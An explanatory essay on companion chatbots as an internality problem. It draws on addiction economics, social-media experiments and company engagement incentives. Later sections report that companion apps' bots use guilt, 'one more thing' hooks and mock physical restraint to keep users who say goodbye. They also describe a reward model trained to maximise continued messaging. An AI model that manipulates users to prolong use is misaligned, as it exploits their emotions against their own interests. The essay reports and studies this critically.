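# Regulating engagement-maximising companion AI as an internality problem

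## What is an internality, and why might companion AI create one?

An internality is a cost or benefit that people impose on their future selves but do not consider when they choose. The word comes from externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on other people and is not reflected in the price. Cigarettes produce both. If a smoker develops lung disease at sixty, that harm is an internality to the extent that they gave it no weight when buying cigarettes at thirty. The harm to a partner who breathes the smoke at home is an externality, because the partner had no part in the purchase.

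Taxing or restricting a product is harder to justify when it creates an internality than when it hurts bystanders, because the rule overrides the choice of the same person it protects. Textbook economics presumes that adults have already considered what a product will do to them, and where that is true there is nothing to correct. An internality exists only when people leave some consequence for themselves out of account. A smoker who knows the odds of cancer, weighs them fully and smokes anyway suffers a harm, perhaps an enormous one, but not an internality. The ignored consequence can also be a benefit, as when people exercise too little at forty because they give no thought to their hearts at seventy.

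Companion chatbots are a newer possible source of internalities than cigarettes. Someone might enjoy talking to one late into the night, then sleep badly and let a friendship lapse, without having taken either loss into account. The poor sleep and the loneliness that follows would be internalities, while the friend's loss would be an externality.

### Where the idea comes from

The term goes back to *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (1993), in which Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues wrote of a "within-person externality, or 'internality'". They studied melioration in choices between simple alternatives. A person who meliorates takes whichever option is most rewarding at the moment, without regard to how taking it changes the options' later rewards.

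Herrnstein and colleagues illustrated the idea with a diner who gets free hamburger and caviar. Hamburger is equally enjoyable however often the diner eats it, while caviar becomes less enjoyable with repetition. Suppose, to simplify their algebra, that one more serving of caviar adds v to tonight's pleasure and subtracts d from the pleasure of later servings. A diner who counted both effects would compare v − d with the pleasure of a hamburger, and would ration the caviar so that it stayed special. A meliorator compares only v, and keeps eating caviar until it is no better than hamburger. Herrnstein and colleagues gave the later effect a weight μ, from 0 for pure melioration to 1 for full foresight, so a person acts on v − μd. The internality is (1 − μ)d, the part of the later loss that the person ignores.

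Their other example is closer to companion AI. A workaholic gives too little weight to what long hours do to family and friends. As those relationships sour, evenings at home become less pleasant and the office becomes relatively more appealing, so the person works even more. If a chatbot crowded out friends in the same way, each neglected friendship would make the chatbot relatively more attractive, and a person could become a heavy user through a series of evening choices that each seemed sensible.

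People fall into such traps in the laboratory. In a 1986 experiment that Herrnstein and colleagues recount, 17 volunteers spent ten minutes pressing either of two keys, earning two cents per press. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often a volunteer had pressed key 1 in the previous ten choices. The best plan was therefore to press key 2 every time. No volunteer did so, and all but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2. More than 40% pressed key 1 at least nine times in ten, although pressing only key 1 earned just 67% of the money available. In the six newer procedures of the 1993 paper, people did worse when the effect of a choice was spread over more later choices.

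The stakes in these experiments were small and the task was artificial, and the same researchers thought melioration "clearly inadequate" as a general theory of human choice. People refuse drugs for fear of addiction and skip lunch to enjoy dinner. But the experiments do show that people can miss an internality even when it is simple, unfolds within minutes and costs them money. Any effects of a companion would unfold over months.

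### Why people overlook their own future costs

One reason is present focus, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens right now, beyond any steady preference for sooner over later. A person who at noon would choose to be asleep by eleven may, when eleven comes, choose another half hour of conversation instead. Economists call it a self-control problem when people consume more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. The problem does not require ignorance, since a workaholic may know that the hours are too long and still find the work irresistible.

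People may also overlook habit formation, in which use today raises demand tomorrow. Someone may correctly judge whether tonight's conversation is worthwhile given their current preferences, but miss that it changes what they will want next month. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) describes a study in collaboration with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for taking personal issues to an AI rose by 11.6% and the preference for taking them to a human fell by 10.3%. Neither changed much among those assigned to impersonal topics. These are stated preferences, which may not match later behaviour. A change in preferences is part of an internality only if it leaves the person worse off and they failed to account for it at the start.

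New users also lack information, because they cannot easily know how the hundredth conversation will feel. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave UK adults a month of conversations with versions of one chatbot that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the more distant versions. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Anyone who decides to make a companion part of daily life based on the first session is likely to expect too much of later ones.

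The remedy depends on which of these is at work. Better information should help people who lack it, but do little for those who already know and cannot stop. Even when ignorance seems to be the only problem, information may not be enough. When Herrnstein and colleagues gave volunteers explicit instructions on how to earn the most, the instructions only partly overcame the pull of the option that paid better at the moment. Economists have since built formal models of addiction around these lapses.

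### What counts as companion AI, and who uses it

Companion AI means a conversational system that a company designs, or a person uses, for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. The definition covers dedicated apps such as Replika, Nomi, Chai and Character.AI. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) lists their usual features: a persistent persona, expressions of affection, memory for personal details, often a customisable avatar, and in some products romantic or sexual interaction. The definition also covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which their makers sell for writing, coding and looking things up, but which many people also talk to about their lives. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) scanned 110 companion platforms and found products for care, transactional companionship and what it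 calls mating-oriented companionship, but concluded that relationships with general-purpose tools still dominated.

In spring 2025, before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, about their past use of AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. In the past year, 33% had used it this way, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used a dedicated companion product, while 68% had used a general-purpose one.

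Those last two percentages have a different base from the others. According to the caption in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the frequencies are shares of all 2,028 participants, while the product figures are shares of the people who reported any companionship use, who could name several products. The 5% is therefore under 2% of the whole sample, and the 68% is a little over a fifth. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* gave general assistants "nearly six out of 10" emotional interactions, but the survey asked people which products they had used and did not count interactions. General assistants are far ahead on either number. The participants behind the 33% figure came from an online research panel and had signed up for a study, so they may be readier to use AI than the average adult.

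Later surveys also suggest that many people use AI for support or companionship, though they asked different questions of different groups. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), 31% of regular users of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, turned to them for personal and emotional support in December 2025, while a "small but notable minority" talked to characters on companion apps. In the United States, 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with such models, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026). A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, regard the bot as a friend. The habit may be even more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People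 Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion.

### The trouble with a rule for "companion apps"

UK survey figures suggest that a rule covering only products marketed as companions would miss about nineteen in twenty of the people who use AI for company. The survey didn't measure how long people spent talking, and users of dedicated apps may well talk for longer, so the rule might miss a smaller share of the hours.

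Shi and colleagues raise this objection to California's Senate Bill 243, an October 2025 law that requires safeguards from companies offering companion chatbots. They grant that its definition of a companion chatbot is reasonably broad, but want it to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unambiguously, because emotional support often begins by accident. For example, a worker might ask for help with a tense email and end up venting about the colleague, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor might mention being frightened. If the reply is kind, they may come back for more of that kindness. This matters for internalities because someone who drifts into confiding in a writing assistant may never have been prompted to consider the costs, whereas someone who downloads Replika has at least made a decision and could have weighed them then.

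Widening the rule to limit the whole assistant also has a drawback, because the limit would fall mostly on tasks such as emails, code and homework. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults now use chatbots, and *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) presents a May 2026 poll in which 65% of respondents had used a large language model in the past week. Most of this use has nothing to do with companionship. Shi and colleagues cite the companies' own reports that about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support.

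The remaining option, which Shi and colleagues favour, is to regulate the use rather than the product category. They would have the system notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support. This fits the problem better, but it requires the company to keep judging what sort of conversation each customer is having, and some people will find that monitoring more intrusive than the chatbot itself.

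### When is heavy use a mistake?

Companies earn money from these products through subscriptions, advertising, and charges for extras such as additional messages, images or voice calls. Most of this income depends on engagement (measured use, such as minutes, messages or return visits) or retention (the share of users who return or keep paying after a given time), so companies have a reason to design for both. But a company that profits from long conversations may simply be selling something people like.

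Heavy use alone does not prove an internality. Someone who spends two hours a night with a chatbot may find it worth the time, particularly if they would otherwise have watched television. Fraser and colleagues, who want much stricter regulation, still hold that relationships with companion AI are not inherently pathological and often complement human ones. Loneliness among users does not prove an internality either. The young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but Gault reports that the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to chatbot use, chatbot use led to loneliness, or something else caused both.

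Distress at losing access is more suggestive. During an outage of Character.AI, the AI Security Institute saw posts on the app's Reddit forum jump to more than 30 times their usual hourly rate, and many people posting in such outages described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. But these people were upset enough to post, and people also grieve when a good friend moves away. Users' own judgements are more relevant. In the poll by Rainie and Anderson, 39% of users said they were growing overly dependent on language models, although the question was about getting answers without thinking for oneself, and people can say yes to a pollster without having to act on it.

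Evidence of an internality would be a gap between what people do and what the same people would choose in advance, knowing how the habit grows. Researchers could look for this gap by testing whether users will give up money to have their own access limited next week, whether they predict their future use correctly, or whether, after a month away, they want to go back to their old amount of use. A regulator would also need to know the size of the gap in dollars per hour for different kinds of user, since an ignored cost of ten cents an hour hardly justifies a law but one of ten dollars might.

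## How do economists model addiction and measure overuse?

Economists disagree about whether addiction involves a mistake. In the model that long dominated the field, addicts do exactly what they would have planned to do, so there is no internality, however heavy their use. Later models include specific mistakes, such as giving in to temptation or overlooking habit formation, which lets economists estimate the cost of those mistakes in dollars. A 2020 experiment produced such an estimate for social media.

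### The addict who makes no mistake

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) call a good addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more of it later. By this definition, people can become addicted to television, work, religion or other people as well as to heroin. Their model treats past use as a stock that grows with every dose and decays at a steady rate. The larger the stock, the more the person wants the next dose. If the addiction is harmful, the stock also lowers well-being or earnings directly, so the same dose gives less satisfaction than it once did.

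The addict in this model knows all of that and plans around it. Before smoking, they compare the pleasure with the full price, which is the shop price plus the money value of the later damage to them. If a pack costs $8 and a smoker puts the later damage at $20, they buy it only if it is worth at least $28 to them.

In Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction, people can still ruin their health. A strong addiction has a tipping point. Use falls to zero if a person's stock of past use is below that point and climbs to a high level if it is above. A divorce or a tour of duty in Vietnam can push someone past the tipping point, and the habit then outlasts the stress. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often miserable, but argue that taking the drug away would make them more miserable. On this view, only harm to other people could justify a tax or a ban.

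They had some evidence that smokers think ahead. In the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, cigarette consumption per person fell by 34%. Smoking among men in their early twenties fell by over a third, although the diseases were decades away for them. This is hard to explain if smokers ignore the future, but it shows only that they give the future some weight. Giving it too little weight is enough to create an internality.

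The model also does not easily explain people who want to quit and fail. Becker and Murphy compare them to single people who want to marry but have not, and who will act once the long-term benefit exceeds the short-term loss. That may be true of many smokers, but it does not explain why someone would pay to make cigarettes harder for themselves to get, since a person who always follows their own plan gains nothing by restricting their later choices. The model also counts almost any degree of impatience as rational, though Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether someone who entirely neglects the future should be called rational.

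### People who look ahead and still break their plans

In *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), Gruber and Köszegi showed that people can plan ahead without sticking to the plan. They studied the months between a US state passing a cigarette tax rise and the rise taking effect. They tracked smoking month by month using birth records, which from 1989 noted how much most mothers smoked. Smoking fell before the rise took effect, so these smokers were looking ahead.

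Gruber and Köszegi then changed one thing in Becker and Murphy's model. Their smoker gives full weight to the present and multiplies everything later by β, a number below one, on top of any ordinary discounting. Suppose another hour with a chatbot tonight is worth $10 and will cost $11 in tiredness tomorrow, and β is 0.9. Yesterday, both amounts were in the future, so β reduced them by the same proportion and the cost still outweighed the pleasure. Tonight, the pleasure counts in full and the tiredness counts for only $9.90, so the person stays up. β plays the same role as μ in the hamburger and caviar example.

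Some people know they will do this, and may look for ways to limit their own future choices. Others are naive, meaning they underestimate their future self-control problems. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey in which 56% of high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue.

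If a person wants one thing in advance and another in the moment, a regulator has to decide which preference to respect. Gruber and Köszegi choose the long-run preferences, the ones a person would use to vote today on a tax that starts tomorrow. But a small tax helps people even by their in-the-moment preferences, because smoking slightly less today is almost no loss to them and they gain from smoking less on all later days. This partly answers the reasonable objection that in-the-moment preferences are just as real as long-run ones.

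Counting only earlier death, Gruber and Köszegi put the cost of a pack of cigarettes to the smoker at $30.45. They call the whole amount an internality, but a smoker with a β of 0.9 already takes nine-tenths of it into account, so the ignored part is about $3. They estimate that the right tax to correct for this is at least $1 a pack. It is less than $3 because smokers who know their own weakness already smoke a little less to restrain their later selves, and it would be higher for naive smokers.

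Their data could not show whether β was below one, because a rational addict and a smoker with a self-control problem would both cut down before a tax rise, and the estimates were too imprecise to tell them apart. A chatbot company's records of minutes used and prices charged might well have the same limitation.

### Cues that bypass the choice

In Gruber and Köszegi's model, smokers still do what they most want at the moment of smoking. Bernheim and Rangel (2004) drop that assumption in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*. They start from the premises that addicts' use is frequently a mistake triggered by cues in their surroundings, and that experience with the substance makes people more sensitive to those cues.

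An earlier version, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), describes two modes of decision-making. In the cold mode, a person considers every option and consequence. A cue can trigger a hot mode, in which they take the drug regardless of their preferences, and past use makes the hot mode more likely. As evidence, Bernheim and Rangel cite soldiers who became addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam and relapsed much less than other young male addicts, plausibly because there were fewer reminders of the drug at home. They also note that recovering alcoholics keep attending meetings for years without learning anything new, which suggests that the meetings help by keeping the consequences of drinking in mind.

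This version of addiction weakens the case for relying on price. Someone in the hot mode will consume even at a higher price, although that price may still discourage the earlier use that made the hot mode likely. Bernheim and Rangel find circumstances in which the best policy is to subsidise a substance even though people consume too much of it. They also find circumstances in which a ban might work better than a tax. If companion chatbots were addictive in this way, removing a notification could do more good than charging for the conversation that follows it.

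### A model with habit and temptation

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, built a model simple enough to estimate from an experiment. Let x be the hours a day that a person spends on an app, and s the stock of habit that they bring to it. Time runs in periods, which last three weeks in the experiment. Habit changes from one period to the next as follows:

s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t))

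The number ρ is at least 0 and below 1. It is the share of old habit and current use that survives into the next period. The person's enjoyment in a period, in dollars, is:

u = (η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x

Here ξ is the appeal of the first hour to someone with no habit, and p is the price of an hour, which is zero for most social media. Because η is negative, each further hour is worth less than the one before. Each unit of habit adds ζ to the value of an hour. The parameter φ is the effect, good or bad, that habit has on the person regardless of how much they use the app today.

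One more hour is therefore worth ξ − p + ζs − |η|x. A person choosing in advance, with no thought for how the habit will grow, would stop where this reaches zero. In the moment, temptation adds γ, in dollars per hour, and the person carries on until:

x = (ξ − p + ζs + γ)/|η|

Two more symbols describe failures of foresight. The first, γ̃, is the temptation people expect to feel. If it is less than γ, the temptation they actually feel, they are naive and will use the app more than they predict. The second, α, measures projection bias, which here means choosing as if today's use will not change tomorrow's habit. It ranges from 0, where people take full account of habit, to 1, where they ignore it. Becker and Murphy's rational addict is the special case in which α, γ and γ̃ are all zero.

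### How habit multiplies overuse

If a user ignores habit completely (α = 1) and there is no habit formation, temptation raises their use by γ/|η|. If temptation is worth $1 an hour (γ = 1) and each extra hour a day is worth $1 less than the one before (|η| = 1), they use the app one hour a day too much.

With habit formation, the extra hour strengthens the habit, and the habit adds more use. In the long run the stock settles where s = ρ(s + x), which gives s = ρx/(1−ρ). Putting this into the equation for x and collecting terms gives:

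x = (ξ − p + γ)/(|η| − ζρ/(1−ρ))

Setting γ to zero gives the same person's use without temptation. The difference is the overuse:

γ/(|η| − ζρ/(1−ρ))

If |η| = 1, ζ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, then ρ/(1−ρ) is 1, the denominator is 0.5, and overuse is 2γ, twice what it would be without habit. The doubling is gradual. An extra hour a day eventually adds one unit of habit, which adds half an hour of use. That half hour adds half a unit of habit and another quarter of an hour of use, and so on, so the total approaches two hours. If ζρ/(1−ρ) were as large as |η|, the additions would not shrink, and use would keep climbing, as it does beyond Becker and Murphy's tipping point.

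This formula covers only the overuse caused by temptation. A person who ignores habit also ignores its effect on their later enjoyment, which is ζx + φ for each unit of habit. ζx is positive because habit makes hours of use more valuable, so habit reduces later enjoyment only if φ is negative enough to outweigh ζx. With a companion AI, shared memories might make later conversations better, while lost friendships would lower φ. Allcott and colleagues could not estimate φ, so they could not determine whether inattention to habit makes people use social media too much or too little.

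### Paying people to cut down, and letting them set limits

In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues used Facebook and Instagram adverts to recruit about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Participants installed an app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so its results for "social media" include ordinary web browsing. Participants were spending an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps in total.

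A random quarter of participants learned that they would earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during a three-week period starting three weeks later. During that period, they used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a cut of 39%. After the bonus ended, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that, as habit formation predicts.

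Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would still affect their use after the payments ended. A person who acted on that knowledge would have started cutting down during the three-week wait, to make the bonus easier to earn. But in the second half of the wait, people who expected the bonus used the apps for only about 2 minutes a day less, compared with about 16 if they had fully accounted for habit. If companion users also know about habit but mostly fail to act on it, a warning that chatbots are habit-forming may not change much.

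The researchers also let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits on their own apps, starting the next day. Most could override a limit, usually after a delay. The researchers used surveys to encourage people to try the limits but did not pay them to do so. During the experiment, 89% set a limit tight enough that it would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, but about half of this time went to other apps on the same phone.

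Participants chose between keeping the limits for another three weeks and taking various sums of money to lose them. On average, they gave up $4.20 to keep the limits. About 58% gave up something, and a fifth gave up more than $10. People without the bonus or the limits were also slightly naive about their future use. They underestimated how much they would use the apps over the next three weeks by 6 minutes a day, even though they had just seen their recent average in each survey.

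### From the experiment to 48 minutes a day

The main parameters can be calculated from a few of these results. A bonus of $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes a day, or 0.93 hours, so |η| is 2.50/0.93, or about 2.68. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. At the same price response, a charge of $1.09 an hour would have cut use by the same amount, so γ is $1.09. The calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation. If they removed only part of it, γ is higher. Allcott and colleagues' other methods give estimates of γ between about $1 and $3.

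| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | share of habit and current use that survives three weeks | 0.30 |
| η | change in the value of an hour as daily use rises by an hour | −$2.68 |
| ζ | value that one unit of habit adds to an hour | $3.08 |
| γ | temptation, per hour | $1.09 |
| γ − γ̃ | temptation that people fail to foresee, per hour | $0.27 |
| α | projection bias | 0.90 |

With these numbers, and α rounded up to 1, overuse would be 24 minutes a day without habit formation. Habit formation reduces the denominator from 2.68 to about 1.37, which raises overuse to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use. It therefore roughly doubles overuse, as in the simple example.

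The 48-minute estimate of overuse deserves less confidence than the 22-minute reduction that the researchers observed. The model predicts that the effect of the limits would grow as people's habits weakened, and the estimated parameters imply a cut of about 41 minutes a day by the last three weeks of the experiment. Instead, the effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to money. The habit parameters are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for ρ from 0.11 to 0.49. However, most of their alternative assumptions gave more than 48 minutes of overuse, as did reweighting the sample to resemble the US population.

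The effect varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start of the experiment, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. A rule designed for the average user would therefore restrict many people with almost no problem and do too little for those with a serious one.

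### What the overuse costs

An hour of overuse costs less than the full γ of $1.09. The first minute beyond what a person would have chosen is almost worth having, and only the last minute falls short at the full hourly rate, so the average shortfall is half of γ. At 24.3 minutes of overuse a day, this comes to about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that participants gave up to keep the limits. Allcott and colleagues put the total for 254 million American social media users at about $20.3 billion a year.

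They compare this with estimates that a single social media platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Both figures can be right because consumer surplus covers all use, including reading a message from an old friend or watching a video on how to fix a boiler. The $20.3 billion covers only the last minutes of use each day, which people would have chosen to skip and which made little difference to them either way.

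By the experiment's estimates, the apps would be worth about $6 a day to the average participant, and overuse would take away 22 cents of that. The $6 figure rests on the bold assumption that the value of an hour keeps rising along the same straight line as use falls to zero. A ban would remove the loss but also destroy a benefit more than 25 times as large, whereas a remedy that removed only the unwanted minutes would leave people better off.

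The $4.62 estimate may be too low. It uses the 24 minutes of overuse without habit, and it assumes everyone has average temptation. In this model the loss rises with the square of temptation, γ, so a person with three times the temptation loses nine times as much. When temptation varies between people, a calculation based on the average understates the total loss, most of which falls on a minority. The estimate also leaves out φ, the direct effect of the habit. After a year of using social media less, people might find more peace of mind than the calculation allows for, or they might miss their online friends.

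Studies in which people stop using social media give some idea of these other effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and two co-authors found in 2020 that four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. A 2025 study that kept people off Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks found a gain of about 0.05 on a related index. The $2.50 bonus also raised well-being by 0.09, mainly because people found it easier to concentrate, and had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. A gain of 0.09 is roughly 25 to 40% of the effect of interventions such as self-help therapy. So people feel slightly better without a product they value highly, which fits the idea that some of their use is a mistake. But these are averages over a few weeks, and a well-being survey may miss other things people want from social media, such as keeping up with the news.

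### The collective trap, and why companion AI may not have one

People may also use social media because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied the value of social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). As Allcott and colleagues summarise the result, users report a benefit when they judge their own use in isolation, but the overall effect is negative once harm to non-users is included. Someone may wish a platform did not exist and still use it, because being the only one to leave would mean missing out on what their friends are doing.

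This is mainly an externality, since each user makes life worse for the people who stay away. Even a student with perfect self-control might join a platform they dislike because the whole class is on it. Limiting only that student's use would not solve the problem, but limiting everyone's use might. The externality also casts doubt on the consumer surplus figures, because part of a platform's value to its users may come from avoiding a penalty that the platform itself created.

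The trap can also make internalities worse. If one person's overuse draws in their friends, the friends form habits too, and their activity gives the first person more reason to return. Where this happens, self-control problems increase total use by more than Allcott and colleagues estimated, because their model leaves out this feedback.

Companion AI mostly lacks the features that create such a trap. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, and recent platforms also need many people to make videos and posts. A companion writes its own replies, which are no warmer if the user's friends also have accounts. Someone who deletes Replika may grieve for the character but does not lose touch with their classmates. The exceptions would be apps in which users create characters for one another or talk to them in groups. A private companion also has no endless feed of other people's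 posts or autoplaying videos, although a company can encourage long conversations in other ways.

One of the strongest arguments for regulating social media therefore applies only weakly to companion AI. Heavy users may still harm others by neglecting a partner or a friend, but they do not force anyone else to sign up. The case for protecting adult users has to rest more on how companion AI affects them.

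The size of that effect could differ from the social media estimates in either direction. Habit could be stronger, meaning a higher ζ, if a companion becomes harder to replace as it remembers more. But the appeal may fade as the novelty wears off, as the month-long British trial suggests. Testing the bonus and the limits with companion users would give estimates of γ, ζ and ρ for these products. It would also show whether people spent the time they saved with friends or on another chatbot.

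## Why would a company build a product that people overuse?

The social media experiment treated temptation, γ, as a fact about each user. A company that makes a chatbot has some control over temptation, because it decides how the bot replies to someone who is bored, lonely or about to go to bed, and it can test which replies keep people talking. Even without ill will, a team that wants to make a popular product, and measures popularity by use, may end up with one that people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

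### How engagement becomes the objective

Chai Research, whose app offers bots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, has described the process in detail. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-J, an open language model that was small even then. They trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

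The researchers then collected 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with a reply from the bot. For each reply, the logs recorded how many more messages the user sent, whether they pressed a button to get a different reply, and sometimes a star rating. The researchers used these records to label replies automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was true, kind or good for the user. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it.

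A second, smaller language model, called a reward model, was trained on the labels. Given the recent conversation and a possible reply, it estimated the probability that the reply would be labelled "engaging". Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed only the one with the highest estimate.

Finally, the researchers tested the results on live users. They assigned people at random to the chatbot with or without a reward model and compared the length of their conversations, usually over twelve hours. The most promising versions went to groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. One of these longer tests compared three reward models with the plain chatbot:

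| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so if 10 in 100 new users of the plain chatbot were still active on day 30, the version with the best retention would have kept about 13. The paper's abstract links that gain to conversations up to 70% longer, but the version that achieved it made them only 17% longer. The version with the longest conversations brought back the fewest people of the three. A company that pursues longer conversations may therefore gain little retention, and vice versa.

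Users' star ratings of replies were less useful. Reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by only 1 to 10%, perhaps because 84% of ratings were the maximum. A reward model trained on 24 million examples of user behaviour lengthened conversations by about 50%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off as the data grew. Irvine and colleagues also planned to retrain the chatbot itself on the latest conversations, so that a more popular chatbot would generate more data for making it more popular still.

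The models in this work are long obsolete, and the paper is evidence of what one company did in 2023, not of what its competitors do now. But the method would work with any chatbot, and its obvious weakness is that it can reward replies that stop users from leaving. Suppose a user types "goodnight". If the bot answers "sleep well" and the conversation ends, the reply counts as a failure, but if it answers that it has a secret to share and the user sends two more messages, the reply counts as a success. The reward model can learn to score replies like the second one higher without anyone at the company deciding to keep people up.

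### What happens when people say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones. The researchers then had a language model pose as a user on six popular companion apps. It held 200 conversations on each app, in which it exchanged four messages with a bot and then said it was leaving.

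On the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies used some emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Most often the bot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies it said it would suffer if left alone, or acted out physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. It never used any of these tactics, so the technology clearly doesn't require them.

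Chai, the company known to have trained for longer conversations, had the lowest rate of clingy replies of the five, which makes it harder to conclude that engagement training taught the other bots to cling. But Chai's methods may have changed between 2023 and 2025, and each test conversation was very short. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the replies came from training, from developers' instructions or from somewhere else. A bot that has learned from fiction might be imitating the clingy lovers in novels.

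Their experiments show that the tactics work. In the first, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, then said goodbye. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a plain farewell from the bot, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the bot said it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics, which included guilt and mock force, kept them for between 42 and 63 seconds.

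Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One participant, whom the bot had pretended to grab by the arm, offered to come back after eight o'clock. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" message worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a close bond.

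The most effective message added 82 seconds of use. At the $1.09 an hour that Allcott and colleagues estimated for the temptation of social media, that is a cost of at most two and a half cents. The researchers also told participants to say goodbye, so many had no plan of their own to break. The result is still worrying because people didn't enjoy the extra use more, and because a companion can repeat the message every night. Nobody in these experiments used the bot for long enough to show whether people learn to ignore such messages.

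### Why a well-meaning company can make the same mistake

A company might want only to make its users happy, but judge their happiness by how long they talk because it has no better measure. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

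Their model gives the user two selves. The thoughtful self values each item, which here could be a reply from a companion, at v on average. Reading it takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each reply, the thoughtful self remains interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, further replies are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self does not weigh anything up. With probability p, a reply hooks it and the user carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The expected length of a session, in replies, is:

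1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

The first part is what the thoughtful self wants, and the second is what the impulsive self adds. The expected net value to the user is:

(v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Each wanted reply brings a gain of v − W, while each unwanted one costs W, because the time had a better use. Suppose v is 1.4 and W is 1:

| Version of the chatbot | Replies read | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
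| Original (q = 4/5, p = 0) | 5 | 2.0 |
| More interesting (q = 5/6, p = 0) | 6 | 2.4 |
| More moreish (q = 4/5, p = 1/2) | 6 | 1.0 |
| More moreish still (q = 4/5, p = 2/3) | 7 | 0 |

A company that sees only the number of replies cannot distinguish the second version from the third. Both raise the number from five to six, but one makes the user better off and the other halves the value of the visit. If the company can change only moreishness, it will keep increasing moreishness until the user reads seven replies and gets no overall value from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens in such cases. Any further increase would make the user quit, so the company's data would show engagement climbing steadily and then collapsing.

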